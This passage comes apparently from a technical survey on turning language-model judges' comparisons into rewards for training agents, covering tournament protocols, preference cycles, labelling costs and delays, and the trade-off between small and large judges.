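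$$A_i^k = A_i + \max(A_i, 0)\, g_i^k$$

The winner of an eight-way tournament has an advantage of 1.53. Its most credited step gets 3.06, and a step the judge never named keeps 1.53. Trajectories with negative advantages get no adjustment, so the method emphasises good steps but doesn't identify bad ones. ArenaFlow also collects strategies from winning trajectories and adds the useful ones to the agent's prompt on later tasks.

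### Scoring and comparing under equal conditions

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested scoring against comparing more fairly in *Tournament-GRPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write research reports using web search and a page reader, with eight attempts per question. The methods used the same training data, judge model and number of attempts, and differed only in how they turned the judge's verdicts into rewards.

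Their own method runs a whole tournament $M$ times with a new random draw each time. In each round, the judge sees small groups of reports and picks the ones that advance, and every win earns a point. If a report's total is $s_i$, and the lowest and highest totals in its group are $s_{\text{low}}$ and $s_{\text{high}}$, its reward is a number from 0 to 1:

$$r_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\text{low}}}{s_{\text{high}} - s_{\text{low}}}$$

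(The full formula also has a tiny constant in the denominator.) Repeating the tournament replaces seeding, since a good report eliminated early in one tournament can do better in the next.

The researchers tried ten versions, with two or four reports per match and one to eight repeats. The scores below are from Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of research questions. The untrained model scored 32.1.

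| Source of the reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per report | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| A score for each criterion, added up | 42.8 | 41.2 |
| A score for each criterion, with GDPO | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| All pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournaments, average of ten versions | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournaments, best version | 52.3 | 55.1 |

Comparing reports worked better than scoring them individually after the first pass, but by the end of the second, GDPO had caught up with comparing all pairs. GDPO scores each report individually, but it normalises each criterion separately before combining them, so a criterion on which the scores vary little still affects the result. With a single overall score, all the gains from the first pass were lost in the second. Comparing may therefore mainly help agents learn sooner, and a good scoring method can make up the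 difference.

The best tournament versions beat every other method, but picking the best of ten exaggerates their advantage. After two passes, six of the ten beat GDPO. The results also follow no clear pattern. With matches of two, three repeats gave scores of 52.3 after the first pass and 47.8 after the second, while four repeats gave 46.3 and then 55.0. More repeats should make the ranking more reliable, so swings this large probably reflect chance differences between training runs. The judge model also graded the benchmark, so the scores may favour agents that learned its preferences.

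### Ranking the whole group in one call

A judge can also read the whole group at once. OpenPipe's *RULER*, a reward function in the company's agent-training library, sends all the trajectories to a language model in one prompt. To shorten the prompt, it includes any shared opening, such as identical system messages, only once. The judge writes a short explanation for each trajectory and a score from 0 to 1, and GRPO uses the scores directly as rewards. If the call to the judge fails, training can skip the group.

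The judge gives each trajectory a numerical score, but it has the whole group in context when it does so. This should make accidental ties less common, although it can still give every trajectory 0.9. OpenPipe recommends groups of four to eight trajectories because larger groups can confuse the judge.

The gaps between scores affect GRPO training, so the company's documentation is not quite right in stating that only the relative rankings matter. Scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. Scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 have the same order but give 0.84, 0.56 and −1.40. The gaps are useful if the judge chooses them carefully and add noise if it does not.

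OpenPipe, the vendor of RULER, reports that agents trained with it slightly outperformed agents trained with hand-written rewards on three of four tasks. Tournament-GRPO offers some independent support for showing a judge several trajectories at once. In its version with matches of four, the judge picked two winners per call, so one tournament among eight reports took three calls. The agent trained this way scored 53.1 after two passes, compared with 50.6 when the judge compared every pair, which needed at least 28 calls. Given how much these results vary, the safest conclusion is that larger matches did no obvious harm.

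The table shows how many calls each method makes for a group of $n$ trajectories. Calls that cover more trajectories are longer, so the number of calls alone does not measure the total compute.

| Method | Calls | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, one order each (MOSAIC) | $n(n-1)/2$ | 6 | 28 | 120 |
| Seeded knockout, both orders (ArenaRL) | $4(n-1)$ | 12 | 28 | 60 |
| Knockout with matches of two, $M$ repeats (Tournament-GRPO) | $M(n-1)$ | $3M$ | $7M$ | $15M$ |
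| Whole group (RULER) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a group of eight trajectories, ArenaRL makes as many judge calls as MOSAIC would, because it judges every match in both orders. MOSAIC judges each pair once in random order, which turns position bias into noise. In one training run, MOSAIC's judge chose the first trajectory in about 60% of comparisons. If both methods judged each pair the same number of times, ArenaRL's knockout would need as many calls as MOSAIC for four trajectories and half as many for eight.

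### When preferences go in a circle

A ranking requires that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Judges' preferences do not always meet this requirement. In MOSAIC's sound-wave group, the judge preferred the trajectory that read the file to the refusal, and the refusal to one of the general answers, but rated that answer equal to the trajectory that read the file.

Random errors alone would produce full cycles quite often. Suppose three trajectories have a true order and the judge gets each pair wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. A cycle appears if only the comparison between best and worst is wrong, or if only that one is right. The total probability is

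$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e)$$

For a judge that is right 70% of the time, this is 21%. Pure guessing would give 25%.

The table shows the advantages under each protocol for a group of four trajectories in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. The knockout values assume that accumulated scores put D last. The single-call values use example judge scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.2.

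| Protocol | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| Knockout, A meets D first | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Knockout, B meets D first | −0.45 | 1.34 | 0.45 | −1.34 |
| One call for the whole group | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.19 | −1.67 |

Comparing all pairs gives the most sensible result. A, B and C each have two wins, so training encourages them equally and discourages D. If the group contained only A, B and C, each would have one win and training would not change the policy.

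In a knockout, the draw decides the winner, because whichever of the three meets D in the first round goes on to win. If A meets D, B beats C in the other match and A beats B in the final. C never plays A, which it would have beaten, and training discourages C. ArenaRL's seeding does not solve this, because the training signal then depends on which trajectory happened to come from greedy decoding. If A is the greedy trajectory, C becomes the top seed by beating it, meets D and wins the tournament. If B is the greedy trajectory, A wins instead.

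Repeating the tournament with random draws, as Tournament-GRPO does, largely fixes the problem. In a single tournament, the winner earns two points, the runner-up one and the others none, so an unlucky draw can leave C with none, the same as D. Over many draws, A, B and C each average one point and D none. The advantages then approach those from comparing all pairs, but with four trajectories, two tournaments already take as many calls as comparing all pairs.

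Scoring the whole group in a single call can never produce a cycle, because numbers always have an order. But the judge's pairwise preferences may still be inconsistent. It may score A above C only because it has to give each a number, even though it would prefer C in a direct comparison. Detecting this requires querying the judge about some of the pairs separately, because the scores alone don't show it.

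## What labelling costs while the agent trains

A hosted judge that labels behaviours during training charges for each query, usually by the token. If training stops until each answer arrives, training also takes longer. A team that hosts the judge itself pays for hardware instead, and that hardware can label only so many behaviours an hour. Offline labelling involves the same expense and delay, but at the start. Motif's labelling can take several days of GPU time, according to Zheng and colleagues, and neither the reward model nor the agent can start training until it finishes.

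The main constraint on labelling depends mostly on how fast the agent produces behaviour. A simulated game can produce tens of thousands of steps a second, far more than an affordable judge could read, so hardware limits how much of the play gets labelled. A batch of language model agents may need several minutes to finish its tasks, so a judge can read everything they do. The main concerns are then the bill and whether training has to wait for labels. Simulated robots fall in between. The simulator is fast, but a hosted model can take several seconds to answer a single query about images, so delay is often the first problem.

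### A fast game and a slow judge

ONI, a system Zheng and colleagues first described in 2024, labels NetHack play while the agent trains. One machine with an A100 (a data-centre GPU) runs 480 copies of the game and updates the policy. Without a judge, it processes about 32,000 game steps a second. The judge, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, runs on a second machine with its own GPU.

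Training never waits for this judge. The process works as follows:

1. The agent plays, and the training program looks for captions that have no label yet.
2. Those captions go into a queue, and a separate program sends them to the judge, newest first.
3. When labels come back, another part of the system stores them without interrupting training.
4. The training program updates the reward model with whatever labels it has and carries on training the policy.

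Taking the newest captions first keeps the judge working on the agent's current behaviour, though some older captions may never reach it. With the judge on, the system ran at 30,000 steps a second when it only stored the labels and 26,000 when it also trained a reward model on them, between 80% and 95% of the original speed.

A full run of 2 billion steps took 19 to 20 hours, during which the judge labelled about 810,000 captions. This works out at 11.5 labels a second, or one for every 2,500 steps. At that rate, the time one GPU would need to label every step is

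$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ steps}}{11.5 \text{ labels per second}} \approx 174 \text{ million seconds} \approx 5.5 \text{ years}$$

Finishing within the 20 hours would take about 2,500 GPUs. NetHack doesn't need all those labels, because most screens show either no message or one the judge has already labelled. In an environment whose observations rarely repeat, labels couldn't be reused this way, and the reward model would have to fill in nearly everything.

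ONI therefore needs a second GPU for each training run, which keeps the judge from slowing training by more than a fifth.

### Three rewards from one judge

Zheng and colleagues used the judge's labels in three ways, and only one of them involves comparisons.

- **Lookup table.** The judge marks single captions as helpful or unhelpful. The agent earns 1 when it sees a caption marked helpful and 0 for any other, including captions without a label.
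- **Classifier.** A small network learns from the same labels to predict whether a caption is helpful. The agent earns 1 when the predicted probability is above one half, so it can earn reward for captions the judge has never seen.
- **Ranking.** The judge compares pairs of captions, and a reward model learns from its preference labels, as in Motif. Motif rescales its rewards using a fixed collection of play. ONI's collection keeps growing, so it uses running averages instead.

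All three versions reduce the reward for repeated captions with Motif's count term.

The researchers tested the methods on the game score and on three tasks that each give a single reward at the end: finding the oracle, reaching the stairs on the third level, and reaching the stairs on the fourth. The classifier matched Motif on everything except the oracle task, where it still did well. It needed no recorded play, so it needed no dense reward to produce the recordings. When the agents trained on the judge's labels alone, the classifier beat Motif on three of four measures of progress through the game. The lookup table was slightly but consistently worse than the classifier.

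The ranking version did no better than the classifier, which is surprising given how much other results in this field favour comparisons. A yes-or-no label gives the same reward for finding a few gold pieces as for finding hundreds. Zheng and colleagues suspect this matters little here because the tasks cover only the start of the game, where few different messages appear. Comparing captions is also slower because each query has to contain two, so the ranking version collected fewer labels in the same time.

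The tasks may also be too easy to show the difference between good and mediocre labels. The word-matching reward described earlier matched or came close to Motif and ONI on all of them, even though it could not distinguish between opposite goals. These experiments are therefore good evidence that a judge can keep up with a fast game, but weaker evidence about which kind of label to collect.

### More labels did not help

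The same researchers gave the judge four older V100 GPUs instead of one, which roughly doubled the number of labels it produced, but the agents did no better on the game score or the oracle task. Many of the extra captions probably resembled ones the judge had already labelled.

When all but 1% of the labels were then discarded before the agent could use them, agents using the lookup table did much worse, while those using the classifier performed about as well as before. If a full run yields 810,000 labels, 1% is roughly 8,000. The lookup table gives no reward for a caption it doesn't contain, but the classifier can extend its labels to similar captions, as Motif's reward model does.

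The NetHack classifier might therefore have been just as good with a judge a hundred times slower. A team with fixed hardware could run a larger judge, let it reason for longer, or share one judge between many training runs.

However, cutting labels in the wrong way can ruin the reward. The classifier requests only one label for each caption, but when the researchers removed duplicate captions from the list that supplies the ranking version's pairs, the agent failed to learn.

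They suggest that the blank caption explains this. It's by far the most common thing the agent sees, so its reward affects almost every moment of training. With duplicates removed, the list levelled off at about 70,000 captions, including a single blank one, so only about one random pair in 35,000 contains it. The judge almost never compares it with anything, and its value in the reward model is estimated from little direct evidence.

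A classifier needs only one label to learn that a blank caption is unhelpful, but a ranking model learns a caption's reward only relative to other captions. It therefore needs many comparisons for a common caption. Sampling the captions in each pair in proportion to how often the agent encounters them provides these comparisons automatically.

### Slow agents and a cheap judge

For language model agents, by contrast, producing a trajectory takes more work than reading it. *Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed accounts of how much work labelling takes. In its method, DARS, an annotator reads each finished trajectory and marks which subgoals each step achieved, undid or repaired, and a program turns the marks into rewards. Because DARS does not compare trajectories, its results are not evidence about preference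 labels. But the annotator reads the same sort of text as a judge would, so its workload is a useful guide to a judge's.

The tasks come from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores such as heating an object and putting it in the right place. Each training step produces 128 trajectories, eight for each of 16 tasks. The annotator, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, receives about 7,000 tokens per trajectory. Labelling one training step uses 0.9 million input tokens and 0.2 million output tokens and costs about 20 cents, so labelling a run of 200 steps costs about 40 dollars.

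Even this estimate is probably too high. In the runs with the smallest policy, Chen and colleagues sent only failed trajectories to the annotator, and the number of calls fell from about 116 per step to 14 as the agent improved. Skipping groups in which every trajectory succeeded could similarly save queries to a preference judge, provided the user doesn't care how the agent succeeded.

The annotator also added a modest delay. A training step took 340–420 seconds with the annotator and 270–400 seconds without it. Other runs were using the same machines and connection. The policy's own text generation took about 75% of the step time.

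Labelling time depends on how promptly the provider answers. In one set of runs, a congested connection stretched the average step to 1,259 seconds. That system sent only eight calls at a time and waited for all eight answers before sending more. A typical answer took 16 seconds, so 128 calls would take more than four minutes even without congestion. Sending all 128 at once could take little longer than a single call. In some runs, connection failures also left 5–12% of trajectories without annotations, and training fell back on the environment's reward for those.

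Letting the annotator reason at length caused another problem. With a limit of 4,000 output tokens, it ran out of tokens before giving an answer on 17% of trajectories, and on as many as 47% of the longest ones. Chen and colleagues switched reasoning off, though they could have raised the limit instead. Switching it off may reduce accuracy somewhat, because other experiments found that judges do better when they write an analysis first.

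To remove their dependence on the provider, they also trained a small annotator by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 23,498 annotations from DeepSeek. On new trajectories, the rewards derived from its annotations had a correlation of 0.81 with DeepSeek's. This is close to the best that could be expected, since two separate passes by DeepSeek had a correlation of 0.86. An agent trained with the small annotator reached 92.2% success, compared with 89.1% for the agent trained with DeepSeek. The difference is within the noise, and each agent was trained only once.

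At the ALFWorld price, the 23,498 annotations would have cost about 37 dollars, roughly as much as annotating one run. The small annotator therefore saves little money unless a team plans many runs. It hardly saved time either, since steps took 506 seconds compared with 512. Its advantage is that it has no rate limits or outages, though it needs a GPU. On a single H100, it handled 61 to 109 of the long ALFWorld prompts a minute, enough to read 128 trajectories in one to two minutes.

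### Counting tokens

Comparing trajectories costs more than annotating them because the judge may have to read each one several times. The number of calls depends on the protocol, as the previous section showed, but the bill depends on tokens. For a group of $n$ trajectories, each $L$ tokens long, the input comes to

| Protocol | Input tokens | n = 8, L = 7,000 | n = 16, L = 7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
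| All pairs, one order each | $n(n-1)L$ | 392,000 | 1,680,000 |
| Plain knockout, one order each | $2(n-1)L$ | 98,000 | 210,000 |
| One joint ranking | $nL$ | 56,000 | 112,000 |

Comparing all pairs of eight trajectories takes 28 calls, each containing two trajectories totalling 14,000 tokens. A plain knockout takes seven of these calls. A joint ranking includes every trajectory once. Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls for all pairs and for the knockout. The token counts exclude the instructions and the judge's answers.

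The DARS annotator reads each trajectory once, as joint ranking does, so its cost of 40 dollars is a rough estimate for joint ranking with the same model. If cost rose in proportion to input, a run would cost about 70 dollars with a knockout and 280 with all pairs. None of these sums is large compared with the cost of the GPUs that train the agent. With a judge that costs 50 times as much per token, the three protocols would cost 2,000, 3,500 and 14,000 dollars, and the choice between them would become important.

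The protocol that uses the fewest tokens can take longer than one that uses more. All 28 comparisons between eight trajectories can run at the same time, but a knockout needs three rounds, and each round has to wait for the winners of the previous one. If every call takes 16 seconds and the provider accepts 28 calls at once, comparing all pairs could take 16 seconds and the knockout 48.

A joint ranking doesn't need rounds of comparisons, but a prompt for ranking eight trajectories is four times as long as one for comparing two. On Plan-RewardBench, several judges did worse than chance when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens. A pair of ALFWorld trajectories is well below that length, but a group of eight is well above it. Newer judges may be more accurate on long inputs, but anyone choosing a joint ranking to save tokens should measure its accuracy on full-length prompts.

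A team can also hide the delay by having the judge read one batch of trajectories while the agent produces the next. Chen and colleagues suggest this for DARS but did not implement it. The policy would then learn from behaviour that is one update old. ONI has a similar lag, since its labels arrive some time after the play they describe.

### Choosing which pairs to ask about

When the agent learns from a reward model trained on the judge's labels, the judge needs to label only a small sample, and choosing that sample well can make it smaller still. The theory of how to choose it comes from the statistics of experimental design. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) applied that theory to reward models for single written answers.

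Most neural reward models end by multiplying a list of features by a list of weights. Write $d$ for the difference between the features of two behaviours, and $p$ for the predicted probability that the judge prefers the first. A label on this pair adds

$$p(1-p)\; d\,d^{\top}$$

to the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely the data determine the weights. Both factors have a plain meaning. $p(1-p)$ is largest when the result is uncertain. It equals 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so a label on an even match is worth 25 times as much as one on a foregone conclusion. The other factor, $d\,d^{\top}$, is large when the two behaviours differ a lot.

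Using either factor alone gives a poor rule. Always choosing the pair closest to 50% may select behaviours that are uncertain only because they are nearly identical, while always choosing very different behaviours wastes queries on comparisons that the reward model already predicts correctly. Shen and colleagues therefore score a whole batch of pairs by the determinant of its total information. The determinant is high only when the batch helps to determine every combination of weights, so ten copies of one useful comparison score badly. They tested eight selection rules with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and two rules from experimental design gave the best and most stable results.

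The formula assumes that the judge's errors follow the Bradley-Terry model. Language models break this assumption when they pick a winner at random from pairs they can't tell apart. Suppose again that each label flips with probability $e$, so that the judge prefers the first behaviour with probability $q = e + (1-2e)p$. The factor $p(1-p)$ then becomes

$$\frac{(1-2e)^2\,\left[p(1-p)\right]^2}{q(1-q)}$$

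This is 0.04 for an even match on which 30% of labels flip and 0.054 for an easier pair with $p = 0.9$ on which 5% flip, so the easier pair is worth more. Without the flips, the even match would be worth nearly three times as much as the easier pair. A rule designed for human labellers may therefore select the pairs that a language model is worst at labelling.

Measured gains from choosing which answers to label vary widely. *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT's evaluations of 1,700 written answers to train a small evaluator, which labelled about nine times as many pairs. Training a model on those pairs improved it by more than a percentage point on two benchmarks, while training on the GPT labels directly improved it by less than 0.1 points. Choosing a more varied set of answers for GPT to evaluate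 added only another 0.3 to 0.6 points on tests of general knowledge. Nearly all the benefit came from using the evaluator to produce more labels. The experiment used Llama 2, a model from 2023, and did not involve agents.

### A cheap labeller with a stronger judge in reserve

Another way to save queries is to let a fast, unreliable labeller handle most pairs and send only the doubtful ones to the expensive judge. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri et al., 2026) presents such a method, ROVED, for MetaWorld's simulated robot arms.

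The faster labeller is an embedding model like CLIP. It scores every image in a 50-step segment by how close it is to the written goal, adds up the scores and labels the segment with the higher total as preferred. Each label takes less than 0.009 seconds, while a query to a vision-language model takes about 5 seconds, more than 500 times as long. But the labels are noisy, and agents trained on the embedding model's scores alone had no meaningful success.

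ROVED checks each cheap label against the reward model's own prediction.

- If the two roughly agree, it keeps the label.
- If the reward model gives the label less than one chance in a thousand, ROVED assumes that the label is wrong and reverses it.
- Everything in between counts as uncertain, and the stronger judge labels some of these pairs, at most 32 for every 128 new ones.

The stronger judge's answers also train two small layers on top of the embedding model, so the embedding model's labels improve over time. Without this training, agents improved at first and then got worse.

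Across eight tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with 50–80% fewer labels from the stronger source. On a few tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the stronger judge, ROVED matched or beat Wang and colleagues' image-comparison method with 10,000 preferences instead of 20,000. At 5 seconds each, 20,000 queries made one after another would take 28 hours, so halving them would save 14 hours.

The embedding model reduced the number of labels further when it had already adapted to a related task. After training on closing a window or opening a door, it needed 75–90% fewer labels than PEBBLE to help a robot open the window or a drawer (in the best case, 2,500 instead of 25,000).

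As with written answers, the cheap labels themselves seem to account for much of the saving. When Ghosh and colleagues sent randomly chosen pairs to the stronger judge, the agents did worse than with ROVED's selection but still reasonably well, and sometimes better than PEBBLE with the same number of strong labels.

The reward model learns partly from the embedding model's labels, so it may pick up that model's systematic errors. The filter would miss these errors, because both models would give the same wrong label and the pair would never go to the stronger judge. Also sending the judge a few random pairs, including some that look certain, would expose such errors at little cost.

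### Ranking several images at once

A single query can also return more than one comparison. If a judge ranks five images, the ranking implies ten pairwise preferences. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) tested whether asking for rankings makes better use of queries than asking for pairs, using GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge on three MetaWorld tasks.

They fitted the reward model with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the judge picks the best image, then the best of the rest, and so on. For three images ranked A, B, C with rewards $r_A$, $r_B$ and $r_C$, the probability is

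$$P(A \succ B \succ C) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}} \cdot \frac{e^{r_B}}{e^{r_B}+e^{r_C}}$$

With rewards of 3, 2 and 1, the formula gives 0.67 × 0.73, or 0.49. With only two images, it reduces to Bradley-Terry. The researchers also tried splitting each ranking into pairs and training on those in the usual way.

The table shows the share of successful attempts at the end of training, averaged over five runs. Each method received four pairs or four rankings in each of 182 rounds.

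| Feedback | Calls per run | Open drawer | Close door | Press button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of 3 | 728 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Ranking of 4 | 728 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Ranking of 5 | 728 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Ranking of 3, split into pairs | 728 | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Ranking of 4, split into pairs | 728 | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Ranking of 5, split into pairs | 728 | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| One pair, one call | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
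| One pair, two calls | 1,456 | 92% | 39% | 28% |

Rankings had no clear benefit over pairwise comparisons. Averaged over the three tasks, the two pairwise methods succeeded 55% and 53% of the time, and the ranking methods between 45% and 60%. Many of these averages have a standard error of 10 to 20 points, so most of the differences between methods could be due to chance. A ranking of five should carry far more information than one pairwise comparison, but the prompt required a complete order even when the differences were subtle, and some of the implied preferences were probably guesses. The two-call method did no better overall than the single-call method, though it used twice as many calls.

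The researchers then reduced labelling to one ranking of three images per round, or 182 calls in total. On the drawer task, success fell to 49%, or 55% when they split the rankings into pairs. With a quarter of the calls, performance was about half that of the pairwise methods. Results were also far less reliable, ranging from complete failure to near-perfect success between runs.

Changing which images the judge saw made a much larger difference. In the main experiments, the program picked images at random from everything the robot had done. Katkuri and colleagues also tried choosing images from different stages of the task, still with one ranking of three images per round. In three runs with this method, success on the drawer task rose from 27% to 93%, matching the best result in the table with an eighth as many calls.

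Three runs of one task are a small sample, and varied images were not enough on the door task, where the same 182 calls gave only 25% and 910 calls gave 62%. Still, the drawer result supports the theory about informative pairs. Random images from an untrained robot mostly show a closed drawer, and the reward model learns nothing from a ranking of three closed drawers, whatever the format.

### What cheaper judges would change

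Lower prices would change some of these choices. If the price per token fell tenfold, the $280 run that compares all pairs would cost $28.

Some of the methods in this section would then no longer be worth using for language model agents. A team that can compare every pair in both orders doesn't need a knockout tournament to save tokens. A judge that needs less compute would make less difference for a game like NetHack. Even with ten times the throughput, one GPU would need more than six months to label every step of a 20-hour run, so the reward model would still have to score most of the steps.

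A team that always wants the newest model as its judge may pay as much for labelling next year as it does now, even if the price of today's judge falls. Longer tasks also cost more to label, because the input to every protocol grows in proportion to trajectory length.

A lower price also doesn't shorten the wait by itself. A provider can cut its price and still take 5 seconds to answer, or still limit how many calls a customer can make at once. Smaller models are often cheaper and faster, so switching to one may also reduce the delay. But in a knockout, each round can't start until the previous one finishes, even if the judge is free.

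## Large judges against small ones

Language models range from under a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to hundreds of billions or more. A model with 8 billion parameters can run on a single GPU. One with a few hundred billion generally knows more and reasons better, but it needs several GPUs or a hosted service, and each label costs more.

The case for making the small model the judge rests on four premises:

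1. The comparison is within the small model's competence, so its labels are right clearly more often than chance.
2. Its remaining errors average out over many labels.
3. The money it saves buys extra labels, and those labels improve the agent.
4. Training does not steer the agent towards behaviours that the judge gets wrong.

The last premise depends on how an agent responds to its reward, which the next section covers. The others concern the judge and its labels, and researchers have tested all of them at least indirectly.

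### Two results from NetHack

Klissarov and colleagues trained Motif agents to reach the third level of the dungeon, using labels from Llama 2 models with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters. The agents received the task's own reward as well as the learned one. Success rates rose with the size of the judge.

Zheng and colleagues later reran Motif with Llama 3.1, a newer generation of the same family, on two other tasks: maximizing the game score and finding the oracle. Over five training runs, they found no significant difference between judges with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, so they used the smaller one in all their own experiments.

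One explanation is that newer small models encode more knowledge. Judging a message of a few words takes some knowledge of the game but little reasoning. Basic facts, such as that a newt is a monster and that stairs lead to other levels, are enough to rank most early messages, and further knowledge rarely changes the ranking. Llama 3.1 8B may encode enough of these facts, while Llama 2 7B may not.

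The choice of tasks could also explain the difference. Rewording the prompt hardly changed Motif's game scores, so the quality of the labels may not affect the score much either. On the oracle task, agents trained with different judges could reach the same success rate through quite different behaviour because of the loophole. Zheng and colleagues' word-matching reward, which needs no judge, also did well on both tasks.

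But word matching also did well on the third-level staircase task, where the size of Llama 2 mattered. If such a crude reward is enough there, Llama 2 7B probably gave poor labels, which suggests that the problem was the model rather than the task. The two teams used different game settings, and neither tested both model generations on the same task, so this is only a modest argument for newer small models.

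### A counting task

Small models fail at some comparisons for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) tried several language models as judges for Darkroom, a game in which an agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid and earns a point for every step it spends on a goal square. The prompt gives the judge the goal and two trajectories, each written as a list of positions. If both trajectories reach the goal, the judge should choose the one that spends more steps there. If neither does, it should choose the one more likely to score later, for example because it ends closer to the goal.

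Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter version trained for mathematics, labelled the pairs poorly, mainly because they miscounted the steps spent on the goal. With the same prompt, GPT-4.1 labelled all 100 randomly sampled pairs correctly. In a sample response, ChatGPT wrote a few lines of Python to count the steps, found 68 in one trajectory and 71 in the other, and chose the second.

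Dong and colleagues attribute GPT-4.1's success to running code, but their test changed both the model and its ability to run code. A 7-billion-parameter model that could run code might also have got every pair right, and GPT-4.1 might have miscounted if it had only read the lists. The test does show that going from 7 to 32 billion parameters did not solve the problem.

Instead of using a larger model, the program that writes out the trajectory could count the steps and put the totals in the prompt, which would take less compute. In Darkroom this would leave the judge with almost nothing to do, because the count is the reward. In a task where the count is one of several considerations, the judge could be left with only the parts of the comparison that a program cannot do.

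### What a more accurate label is worth

If a small judge is competent but less accurate than a large one, the next question is how many of its labels are needed to replace one from the large judge. Suppose the reward model has to learn whether some feature of the behaviour, such as approaching the drawer from the front, makes a trajectory better. Because trajectories also differ in many other ways, even an error-free judge would choose the one with the feature with probability only $\tfrac12 + d$, where $d$ is small.

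By the earlier formula for random errors, a judge with accuracy $a$ shrinks this effect from $d$ to $(2a-1)\,d$. With $n$ labels, the share that favours the feature varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about $1/(2\sqrt n)$. To be confident that the effect is real, it has to be some multiple $z$ of that standard deviation. Setting $(2a-1)\,d = z/(2\sqrt n)$ and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{z^2}{4d^2}\cdot\frac{1}{(2a-1)^2}$$

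The first factor is the same for every judge, so the number of labels needed grows as $1/(2a-1)^2$.

| Judge's accuracy | Labels needed to replace one error-free label |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.2 |
| 90% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 2.8 |
| 70% | 6.3 |
| 65% | 11 |
| 60% | 25 |
| 55% | 100 |

As an illustration, suppose a small judge is right 65% of the time and a large one 80%. Matching the information in one error-free label takes about 11.1 labels from the small judge or 2.8 from the large one, so each large-judge label is worth four small-judge labels. If the large judge costs 20 times as much per label, the price of one of its labels buys 20 from the small judge, which are worth five from the large one. At that price ratio, the small judge would break even at an accuracy of only 57%.

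The exchange rate is somewhat worse for the small judge on clear-cut pairs, where labels vary only because the judge makes mistakes. One large-judge label is then worth 5.7 small-judge labels, still far below 20.

These figures assume that the small judge's extra labels go to new pairs. Taking a majority vote over repeated labels of the same pair is less efficient. A judge that is right 65% of the time needs seven independent votes to reach 80% accuracy on a pair, whereas four of its labels on different pairs carry as much information as one label from the large judge.

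Taken literally, the formula also implies that a judge with 62% accuracy is better value than a perfect one at 20 times the price. Few people would make that trade, with good reason, because the formula assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the behaviour, and a noisy judge is especially vulnerable when this is false.

Suppose, for example, that an error-free judge would choose trajectories with the feature 55% of the time, and that random errors lower this to 53% for the large judge and 51.5% for the small one. If both judges also have a slight bias against the feature, which lowers each share by two points, the large judge still chooses trajectories with the feature 51% of the time, but the small one does so only 49.5% of the time and so favours those without it. Random errors shrink the true effect but not the bias, so a bias too weak to reverse the training signal from an accurate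 judge can reverse the signal from an inaccurate one.

### The same number of queries at twenty times the price

Tu and colleagues tested their method for simulated robot arms on the drawer-opening task with GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o mini, at about 20 times the price per token. GPT-4o's labels were more accurate, and the agents trained on them performed better. GPT-4o also labelled more pairs as equal, which the researchers interpret as caution when two trajectories are similar. They still considered GPT-4o mini better value.

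The experiment does not settle that question, because it gave both judges the same budget of 2,000 queries per run. GPT-4o mini could have answered 40,000 queries for the price of GPT-4o's 2,000, and a fair test of value would compare those two options.

GPT-4o's advantage may not come entirely from its labels. The language model also writes the method's imagined trajectories, and GPT-4o wrote better ones. Label accuracy rises as the policy improves, so the better policy may have caused part of the accuracy gap.

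With so few queries, the price gap hardly matters. A small judge's lower price is a strong reason to choose it only when a project needs a great many labels. Suppose each query contained 2,000 tokens of input. At the price of the annotator DARS used on the ALFWorld household tasks, 2,000 queries would cost about 90 cents, and a judge 20 times as expensive would cost about 18 dollars. With 500,000 queries, the number of pairs Motif used, the costs would be about 220 and 4,400 dollars.

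Those extra labels are useful only if they improve the agent. On NetHack, doubling the number of labels did not help on the game score or the oracle task, the same two tasks on which the larger judge did not help. This overlap is expected if the judge's errors are random, because the information in $n$ labels of accuracy $a$ is proportional to $n(2a-1)^2$, which increases with both the number of labels and the judge's accuracy. Once the reward model has enough information, increasing either should make little difference.

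If new and varied pairs labelled by the small judge no longer improve the agent but switching to the large judge does, the small judge is probably repeating the same mistakes rather than making random ones.

### A lenient judge on a knowledge graph

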